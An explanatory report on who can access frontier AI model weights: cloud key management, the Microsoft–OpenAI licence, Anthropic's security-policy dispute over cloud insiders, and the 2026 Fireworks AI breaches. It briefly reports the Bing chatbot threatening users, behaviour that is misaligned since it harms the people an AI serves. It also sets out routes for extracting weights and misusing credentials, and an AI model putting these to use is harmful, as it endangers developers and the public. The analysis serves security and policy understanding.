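At least two arrangements would fit the published facts. AWS could own the keys. The developer could then withdraw its weights only by asking AWS to act, backed by whatever rights its contract provides. Alternatively, the developer could keep a customer-managed key in its own AWS account and give Bedrock permission to use it. AWS already supports this for models that customers have fine-tuned, so this arrangement would need little new technology. The developer could then disable the key to make AWS's encrypted copies unreadable.

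The June withdrawal doesn't help decide between them, because even a developer with its own key would have had to ask AWS to stop the servers that had already loaded the model.

Poolside, a smaller AI developer, publishes more on this point than Anthropic or OpenAI. Its documentation describes models stored in a Bedrock deployment account that Poolside cannot enter, encrypted with customer-managed keys. "Customer" appears to mean the organisation buying Poolside's service. If so, that organisation can block access to the stored weights and Poolside cannot. AWS's list of Bedrock suppliers still had Poolside as "coming soon" in December 2026, so the documentation may describe a planned or privately arranged service. Even so, it suggests that Bedrock's design allows a party other than AWS to hold a key.

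### Claude bought through AWS but run by Anthropic

Anthropic itself runs Claude Platform on AWS. When the service became generally available on 11 May, AWS (2026) specified that customer data leaves AWS's security boundary. Anthropic warns that prompts may go to its "primary cloud" and that parts of the service may move without notice. Customers can restrict inference to a particular geography.

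AWS runs the models behind OpenAI's Managed Agents on Bedrock, although the product uses OpenAI's software for directing agents. OpenAI refers customers who want its full range of features to its own service.

Claude Platform lets Anthropic serve these customers without putting weights in a Bedrock account. Anthropic decides which servers load the model and can suspend the service itself. But it may rent some of those servers from Amazon or another provider, in which case it still has to consider what that provider's staff can access.

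## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models: when the contract gives the partner the weights

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, much as Amazon runs them on Bedrock. But Microsoft also has a licence to the models, and it builds OpenAI's technology into its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI therefore has little reason to use encryption to keep its weights from Microsoft.

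If the developer of the one-terabyte model granted a partner a similar licence, it could keep the wrapping key in an external key manager and approve each of the partner's requests. But refusing a request would block the partner from using a model it has a right to use, and might breach the contract. It would be simpler to wrap the data key a second time, under a key the partner controls, so that the partner could load the model whenever it liked. Encryption would still protect both companies against thieves.

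OpenAI and Microsoft have not announced which arrangement they use, but they have published the main terms of the licence.

### The October 2025 terms

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) released almost identical summaries of a new agreement. Under it, Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and cover models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

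Microsoft also has rights to "research IP", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. These rights were to end sooner, when an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

The next part of the clause keeps model weights in Microsoft's licence. It begins "research IP does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" and ends "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights". The exclusion removes weights only from the category that expires early. The IPKat (2026), an intellectual property law blog, also reads the clause as giving Microsoft rights to the weights.

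If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, for example, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential training methods but kept its rights to the weights of released models and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. The companies give no separate end date for the rights to weights, but weights are the main part of a model, so those rights probably end in 2032.

The one exception is models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. These do count as research IP, so Microsoft had rights to them too, for the shorter period. They would apparently include a model that OpenAI kept in-house because it seemed too dangerous to sell.

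### The April 2026 amendment

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to the independent analysts Directions on Microsoft (2026). They add that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action. In a joint statement with OpenAI that month, Microsoft insisted that its licence was still exclusive and that Azure would host any ordinary API calls to OpenAI's models arising from the Amazon partnership. (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

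That position lasted two months, until Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April, the day before OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Rights through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Safety guardrails | Apply to models developed after AGI | No mention |
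| Research IP, including internal-only models | Rights until verified AGI or through 2030 | No mention |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products on Azure only, except to US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, with products normally launching first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

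Making the licence non-exclusive doesn't reduce Microsoft's rights to the weights. As the trade publication PPC Land points out, it allows OpenAI to grant comparable rights to other companies. The amendment could therefore increase the number of organisations with rights to the weights. OpenAI doesn't have to grant such broad rights to sell through another cloud, since it could allow the provider only to run a model for customers.

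### What became of the AGI clause

Under the AGI clause, which is no longer in force, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI wrote of licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

This was unusual because it tied a partner's access to how capable the models had become, and it depended on a term, AGI, that nobody could measure. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had defined AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

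The October 2025 agreement removed most of the AGI clause's effect on the weights. Microsoft's rights to models would survive AGI, and OpenAI could no longer declare AGI without the panel's agreement. The April amendment then made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude from this phrase that the clause is gone.

They are right about the payments, and exclusivity until AGI has no effect in a non-exclusive licence. But in October the companies tied the expiry of Microsoft's research IP rights to the panel's decision, and in April they mentioned neither research IP nor the panel. The AGI test might therefore still determine when Microsoft loses its rights to OpenAI's methods and internal-only models. It no longer affects the weights of released models, which Microsoft may use through 2032.

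### A right to the weights and a copy of the weights

A licence is a permission, while possessing the weights means having a readable copy or the means to make one. A company can have either without the other. A licensee may still be waiting for the developer to deliver the weights. A thief has them without permission, and a former licensee may keep a copy after its rights expire.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that the company had the rights, people and computing power to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. He was speaking to the journalist Kara Swisher while OpenAI's board was in dispute with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and an earlier contract was in force. On an earnings call two days after the April 2026 amendment, Nadella said Microsoft had "a frontier model, royalty free, with all the IP rights" until 2032 and "we fully plan to exploit it",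 according to Microsoft's transcript. The finance chief, Amy Hood, linked "royalty free" to the end of Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI.

These remarks show that Microsoft considers its rights broad, but they are weaker evidence that it has the weight files. Nadella talked of having "access" to the IP, and the February joint statement refers to Microsoft's "license and access". Executives can use that word for anything from a stored checkpoint to a service they can call.

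The way Azure works is better evidence. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as a service on machines it operates, so readable copies of the released models exist in those machines' memory. The October terms also limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's IP. That limit would make little sense if Microsoft could only send prompts to finished models, although it might have targeted Microsoft's use of OpenAI's research methods.

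Microsoft very probably has usable copies of OpenAI's released models, but it is much harder to judge whether Microsoft has the internal-only ones. The companies' announcements do not cover who stores the wrapping keys, which Microsoft employees can decrypt a checkpoint, how soon Microsoft receives a new model, or whether it has to delete its copies when the licence ends.

Securities filings add little. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) gave investors the terms by attaching its blog post to a regulatory report, but it "furnished" the post rather than filing it, which carries less legal liability. The risk section of Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), names OpenAI as a long-term strategic partner and warns in general terms that such arrangements can end early or need renegotiating. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, OpenAI submitted the papers for its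 own share offering confidentially in June 2026, so the public could not yet check them for a second account of the licence.

### Whether OpenAI could withdraw a model

Suppose OpenAI discovers, six months after releasing a model, a dangerous ability that testing missed. OpenAI can remove the model from its own service the same day, but it needs Microsoft to remove the model from Microsoft's products.

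Microsoft might well agree, since it owns about 27% of OpenAI and would share the blame for any harm. But if it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, OpenAI would need a contractual right to insist, and the published terms don't include one. The "appropriate safety guardrails" of October 2025 applied to models developed after AGI, and the companies did not explain what the guardrails were or who would set them. The full contract could contain a recall provision that the summaries leave out. Without one, OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft or offer it a safer replacement.

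OpenAI would not be negotiating from a strong position. According to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*, OpenAI warned investors in a 2026 document that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure, but the warning is still fair because OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

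Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it. Neither company mentioned the board when announcing the 2025 and 2026 agreements, so it is unclear what authority it has now, if any.

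The public launch of the Bing chatbot in early 2023 caused a similar disagreement. According to a comment in the online forum discussion *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI advised Microsoft not to launch so soon, but Microsoft went ahead. The chatbot later threatened some users. The commenter argues that Microsoft could likewise fine-tune a future base model less safely and release it. This is a second-hand account and one person's opinion, but the October 2025 terms make the worry reasonable because they give Microsoft rights to the fine-tuning code as well as the weights.

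The same independence could improve safety, because Microsoft can refuse to release a model that OpenAI considers ready, or add its own protections. On the published terms, neither company alone can withdraw a released model from everyone.

### The case for the licence and the case against it

OpenAI needed money and computing power, and the licence was part of what Microsoft got in return. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft had provided $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's accounts. In the financial year ending that month, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including Azure services and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Without the licence, Microsoft would have had less to show for its investment if OpenAI had failed or moved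 to another cloud.

The licence also provides continuity. A hospital or bank that has built its work around Copilot wants it to keep working even if OpenAI goes bankrupt or its board dismisses its chief executive. Microsoft can promise this only if it has both the right to run the model and a copy that OpenAI can't switch off. But such a copy also makes a safety recall difficult. A contract could treat these situations differently, for instance by letting Microsoft keep running a model through a bankruptcy but requiring it to stop after a serious safety finding. OpenAI and Microsoft haven't disclosed whether theirs does.

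The main argument against the licence is that a second organisation has to protect the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each company with a copy has a 2% chance each year of having it stolen, independently of the others. Over the six years from 2027 through 2032, the chance of at least one theft is about 11% with one company and 22% with two. If OpenAI gave a third company a copy on the same terms, the chance would be about 30%.

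This calculation overstates the risk the licence adds. OpenAI would probably rent Azure machines even without the licence, and would still have to worry about Microsoft's data centres. The additional risk comes from what the licence allows beyond hosting, such as extra stored copies, Microsoft engineers with a legitimate reason to open them, and fine-tuned versions that contain most of the original model's value.

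Microsoft spends heavily on security but is also a frequent target. Microsoft says in its annual report that a state-linked group broke into an old test account in late November 2023 by trying common passwords. The group moved from there to employees' email and used what it found to enter some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft does not mention model weights in its account of the attack.

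## Anthropic's security policy and the question of cloud provider staff

A cloud provider that hosts a model's weights may be able to access them even if it has no licence to the model. In 2025, Anthropic and one of its critics argued publicly over whether Anthropic had promised to prevent this. Much of the argument was about whether an Amazon or Google employee counts as an "insider".

### The attackers Anthropic promised to stop

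Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy set out increasingly strict levels of protection called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model needed this level. The main worry was that a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that a thief running a stolen copy could avoid the company's filters and monitoring.

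The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force during the dispute, divided the attackers like this:

| Attacker | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
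| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic, and insiders working for a state | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on unknown software flaws | No |

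Whether an insider is sophisticated depends on access, not skill. A junior technician who can log in to a server running Claude would be a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the sales department would be a basic one.

Anthropic did not exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its security policy covered until 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Before then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the policy still covered theft by a disgruntled engineer with access to the weights. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards, than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

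Excluding these insiders could also weaken protection against attackers who remain in scope, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic's two-person rule reduces that risk. An employee who wants access to weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

Another ASL-3 control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying out the one-terabyte checkpoint would take more than 11 days, which would give Anthropic time to notice. The limit would be less useful against a cloud provider, because the provider runs the network and its staff have physical access to the machines.

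For models in a partner's environment, Anthropic had to document how it would meet the same standard. It required partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, approval for access to model deployments and protection against insider threats.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has four premises:

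1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of the companies would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

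If all four are true, Anthropic was not meeting ASL-3.

For the second premise, Habryka pointed to the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude, and to a partnership with Microsoft that Anthropic had announced that day. For the third, he suggested that a team could alter the access logs or start a new copy of Claude on a machine of its choosing. Anthropic probably had no cameras in the buildings and would struggle to tell whether a provider's logs were genuine. For the fourth, he cited Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference, which recommends protections that most data centres lack.

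Habryka added, with much less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so a wider range of attackers might now be able to reach Claude. He objected that Anthropic was not keeping a specific promise, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models and that "cloud environments are no different". He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May change dealt with the concern. Clinton had shifted from arguing that Anthropic applies the same standard everywhere to arguing that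 the standard doesn't cover this attack.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended the same position at more length. He said the attack was out of scope, and doubted that the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners or that their executives would approve such a theft. For models of that period, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would be enough to keep the weights from those people.

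He also thought it natural to call a partner's staff "insiders". He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including vendors. Another commenter searched RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* and found that its discussions of insider threats nearly always mention only employees.

Habryka had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in security, and reported that they all disagreed with Karnofsky. Habryka roughly estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas he and the people he asked had expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

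But Habryka pointed out that Anthropic's definition depended on access to "systems that process model weights". A data centre manager could have that access without permission to open the weights. Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around but still didn't know why the policy was worded that way.

This clarification weakened his original defence:

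| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Did Anthropic promise to stop an Amazon executive's espionage team? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to systems that process weights (Habryka's reading) | Yes |
| Anyone at any company with access to those systems (how Habryka first understood Karnofsky) | No |
| Anyone at any company with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) | Yes, unless someone taking part has that authorisation |

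Karnofsky guessed that people without authorisation would find it quite difficult to take the weights, even if they could log in to the same machines, but said he wasn't confident of this. He and Habryka still disagreed at the end of the exchange about whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments.

### Which premises hold up

Habryka's reading of "insider" fits the text better. Anthropic defined the term in a footnote to "internal employees", and it justified the May change by referring to the small number of "employees" who might steal a model. It also required partners to have "insider threat protections", so it sometimes used the word for other companies' staff. But requiring partners to guard against those people is hard to reconcile with leaving them out of scope.

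Anthropic had a better defence in its exclusion of about ten very capable non-state groups. Habryka had rejected this in advance, arguing that the theft would need no unknown software flaw and that a list including Amazon and Google would run to far more than ten. But Anthropic defined these groups by their capabilities, whatever method they use in a particular theft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the resources of a state, and Google's Project Zero team is well known for finding unknown flaws. Anthropic excluded such groups on the grounds that a stolen model would add little to their ability to do harm, which is plausibly true of three companies that build AI themselves. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky used this defence in the thread, but it makes the first premise less certain than Habryka thought.

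The second premise is largely right, since AWS runs Claude in its own accounts on Bedrock. But Habryka's evidence for it, the Microsoft announcement, didn't prove that Microsoft had a copy of the weights. A cloud company can sell access to Claude without holding the weights, as AWS does with Claude Platform.

Nobody in the thread rebutted the third premise in detail. An executive could surely get a team into a building, but keeping the visit secret would be harder, because the people who run the building, the logs and the network could each notice.

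One commenter disputed the fourth premise by citing AWS's Nitro servers and their "zero operator access" design, arguing that standing beside a machine doesn't give anyone access to its data. Habryka replied that a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to the hardware could still read the weights. NCC Group's outside review of Nitro doesn't settle this, because none of the seven claims it examined is about someone attaching equipment to a running server's memory. But Habryka didn't demonstrate an attack, and AWS may have physical defences that it doesn't publicise.

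Habryka made a good case that Anthropic had promised more than it intended, but a weaker one that a provider could actually take the weights.

### Would a cloud provider try?

Habryka thought the attack unlikely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, a period that ended in November 2026. If nobody tried, that would be weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, since he had given that outcome a 94% probability.

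In an exchange on Twitter, which he copied into the thread, he described conditions under which theft might pay. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best AI model, stealing Claude raises its chance of having one by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. Then:

expected gain = 30% × 10% = 3% of Microsoft's value

expected loss = 10% × (the fall in value if caught)

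The theft pays on average unless getting caught would cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected that this was not an ordinary business calculation because the executives could go to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions for what he considered a smaller gain. The example shows that large companies sometimes take such risks. But Volkswagen was deceiving regulators, whereas a cloud provider would be stealing from its own customer. If the theft became public, every other customer would have reason to leave.

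### What Anthropic promises now

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy. In order of preference, Anthropic could make an explicit exception for major cloud providers, use a word other than "insider", or at least define the word clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also said he had come to think the policy's level of detail was a mistake.

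Anthropic published the next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in February of that year and adopted none of the three suggestions. The new version is a complete rewrite that omits the list of attackers, the definition of insiders and the requirement to document security in partners' environments. Partners come up only in the duties of the officer responsible for the policy, who has to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships.

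Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which presumably include the controls it required of partners in 2025. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to a published list of attackers. The policy no longer contains the sentence Habryka accused Anthropic of violating, which makes his charge outdated but doesn't answer it.

For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends much stronger security across the industry, including protection against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". That wording suggests an insider need not be an employee. Anthropic also says companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime covered Google and Microsoft, Anthropic could stop planning for the attack Habryka described. Anthropic says it cannot commit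 to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps these passages. Intervening revisions dealt with capability thresholds, reporting and outside review, not partners' environments. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must have a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications. These requirements are less specific than the 2025 list of controls for partners.

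Two other kinds of document now matter more. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet a California law, and says it covers the protection of weights. A commitment about provider staff would be harder to drop quietly there than in a voluntary policy. Anthropic also discusses weight security in an appendix to its regular Risk Reports. According to an analysis by the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cyber capability drove more of the changes in the August 2026 report than anything else, and it features in the weight security appendix. Karnofsky's defence depended on how little a thief could do with the models of 2025, so it gets weaker as models improve.

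Other developers have made similar promises. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed weight security as one of their shared components. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind matched each dangerous capability to one of RAND's five security levels. It recommended level 2, which is meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers, for a model that could help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

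RAND introduces insider threats at level 3. For weapons risks, Google DeepMind was therefore aiming lower than Anthropic, whose list included basic insiders and corporate espionage teams. Google also owns the data centres that run most of its models, so the staff there are its own employees. This largely settles whether they count as insiders, but one of them could still take the weights.

### Approval and logging tools

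Cloud providers offer customers some control over staff access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox covers the rare cases when an engineer needs a customer's data to fix a fault. The engineer files a request, and the customer approves or rejects it. If the customer doesn't respond within four days, the request expires. An approved engineer normally gets eight hours of access.

Google's Access Transparency gives the customer a log of what Google staff did with its content, including the reason and the staff member's location. Access Approval requires staff to get the customer's approval before accessing that content. Both work separately from Key Access Justifications, which controls whether a key manager unwraps a data key.

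All of these tools have exceptions. Microsoft engineers can bypass Customer Lockbox in an emergency such as a major outage, and legal demands for data don't trigger it. Google makes similar exceptions to Access Approval.

It also matters whose account holds the model weights. A developer that rents machines is the customer, so it can refuse a request for access from the provider's engineers. When the provider runs the model in its own account, as AWS does on Bedrock, there is no outside customer to ask about the weights. A bank using the model could at most refuse access to its own prompts and files.

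These tools help against a single curious or careless engineer. They would do much less against the attack Habryka had in mind, because the provider writes the software that sends the requests and keeps the logs, and an executive could order staff to work around it.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

An approval system also depends on the approver understanding the request. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations.

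Defense Department rules kept foreign engineers from handling such data themselves, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances. An engineer in China would take on a maintenance job, meet an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort entered into the government system.

Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that the escorts were trusting the engineers not to do anything malicious but couldn't really tell. Microsoft replied that its staff abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, that it had told the government about the arrangement, and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review process. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

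Although the case ProPublica reported concerned government data rather than model weights, it exposes a problem with Karnofsky's reading of "insider". Only the escorts had authorised access to the Defense Department's systems, but the engineers in China chose the commands. Anyone counting possible attackers by authorised access would have left the engineers out.

Microsoft announced within days that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica then reported that Microsoft had also used them on cloud services for other departments, including Justice and Treasury, and Microsoft said it would make changes there too. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit of the programme. In December 2025, Congress used the annual defence law to bar people in China and other adversary countries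 from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems.

The ban restricts where engineers can be located, and only for Pentagon work. It doesn't require that escorts understand the commands, and it gives private developers such as Anthropic no new say over who maintains the machines that run their models.

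## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026: a serving partner is compromised

The theft Habryka described is still hypothetical, but criminals broke into a serving partner in October 2026. Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, runs open models, whose developers publish the weights, and lets customers train their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

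No company has reported losing the weights of a closed frontier model such as Claude or GPT through Fireworks. The breaches put at risk the weights of customers' own models, which can still be valuable because customers train them on private data.

### Two break-ins in three weeks

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, the passwords, tokens or other secrets that prove to a computer system who is making a request. The intruder used them to read the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, where customers had stored secrets, including tokens that gave access to other services. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's review of the companies' statements, reports that Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

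The second break-in came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder went through the provider to reach the machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. Fireworks said this "led to additional customer data impact" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

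Fireworks attributes the early October breach to a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. Bloomberg reported that Fireworks had not said who was responsible for the second breach. By mid-November, Fireworks also had not explained how the first intruder obtained credentials.

### Were model weights among the stolen data?

On 9 November, Fireworks published a longer list of what the intruders had reached, including account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". David takes the last item to mean incomplete model weights, as does 杨 (2026) in the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. So the reports that the breach affected some customers' weights are correct.

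The meaning of "incomplete" is less clear. It could refer to half-trained models, since training software regularly saves a checkpoint in case of a crash. A thief could run such a model or finish training it. The word could also mean that the intruder copied only some of the files in a checkpoint, such as 300 of 1,000, in which case the copy would probably be useless. The Chinese report uses a word that means "unfinished", which suggests half-trained models. Fireworks has not named the customers or said how it encrypted the files.

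Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the early October breach, in which the intruder used Fireworks's own credentials. The Chinese report gives a single list for both breaches and describes the second as the larger leak, so the link to the first breach is only probable.

Fireworks said it had found no impact on three of its products, including its main inference service, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). 杨 reports that these products don't retain customers' data by default. This protects prompts from later theft, but it can't protect weights in the same way, because a serving partner has to store a checkpoint to start new servers.

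### What the intruder reached at Uber, Cursor and Notion

Three customers have published notices: the ride-hailing company Uber, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Notion, which makes workplace software.

| Customer | Where the data was | What the intruder reached | How the customer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks | Personal details and driving licence images of 149,346 people | Its provider told it on 9 October |
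| Cursor | A storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks | Records of coding sessions, a few of which contained credentials | Its own monitoring detected unauthorised activity |
| Notion | Fireworks's systems | Transcripts of chats with Notion's AI | Fireworks told it on 2 and 6 November |

Uber's data was taken on 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. Uber said in a filing with Iowa's attorney general that someone had used its provider's credentials to read the files (Lilly, 2026, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*). The credentials were valid, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber's notice in California did not name the provider (Claims Journal, 2026, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach*), but Uber has since confirmed that the Fireworks breach affected its drivers (Abdullahi, 2026, *Uber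 Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach*). Uber said it had found no misuse of the data.

At Cursor, the intruder got much further. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the steps:

1. The intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. (An access key is a credential and doesn't decrypt anything itself.)
2. The key opened a read-only storage area containing records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to use them for training.
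3. A few records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. These let the intruder into other online tools that Cursor used, which held archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
4. On 29 October, the intruder used one of the stolen credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store from which Cursor's users download add-ons.

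The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Anthropic's own product was not at fault. Cursor deactivated Fireworks's key. It last detected the intruder on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a simpler loss, in which the intruders reached some of the chat transcripts that Notion had sent Fireworks to classify. The breach affected under 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted all its data there on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might already have customer data. Notion does not mention Fireworks holding any credentials for Notion's systems.

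All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but as David notes, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all.

### Why a customer's own key would not have helped

A thief with a valid credential can get readable weights without breaking the encryption or finding a key. Suppose the developer of the one-terabyte model keeps its encrypted checkpoint in cloud storage and gives a serving partner a credential to fetch it. If a thief steals that credential and requests the file, the storage service treats the request as authorized, decrypts the checkpoint and sends it to the thief.

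Bring your own key (BYOK) does not stop a thief who makes requests through the partner's approved account. Hold your own key (HYOK) doesn't either, because the external key manager approves requests that appear to come from that account. Attested key release could stop the thief, because it also depends on which software makes the request.

None of the companies has described its key management in enough detail to test this directly, so the following answers are inferences from how the three methods work.

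| What the intruder reached | Would BYOK or HYOK have stopped it? | Would attested key release have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in evaluation jobs | No | Possibly, if only the approved evaluation software could unwrap them |
| Account and billing records | No | Unlikely, because Fireworks's staff and ordinary business software need to read them |
| Customers' datasets and unfinished weights, including Notion's transcripts | No, while Fireworks had permission to use them | Probably, if only approved software could get the key and it had no way to export readable files |
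| Data reached through the development machines | No, if those machines had permission to read it | Probably, if the policy excluded development machines |
| Uber's licence images and Cursor's session records | No | Probably, but Fireworks would have had to process them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) |
| Cursor's other tools and its extension store | No | No, because the intruder logged in with further stolen credentials |

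HYOK would have helped with data that Fireworks no longer needed. Cursor's session records were mostly from the previous year. If Cursor had encrypted them under an external key and withdrawn that key when Fireworks finished with them, no one could have used the stolen access key to read them. Deleting the files or cancelling the access key would have worked just as well.

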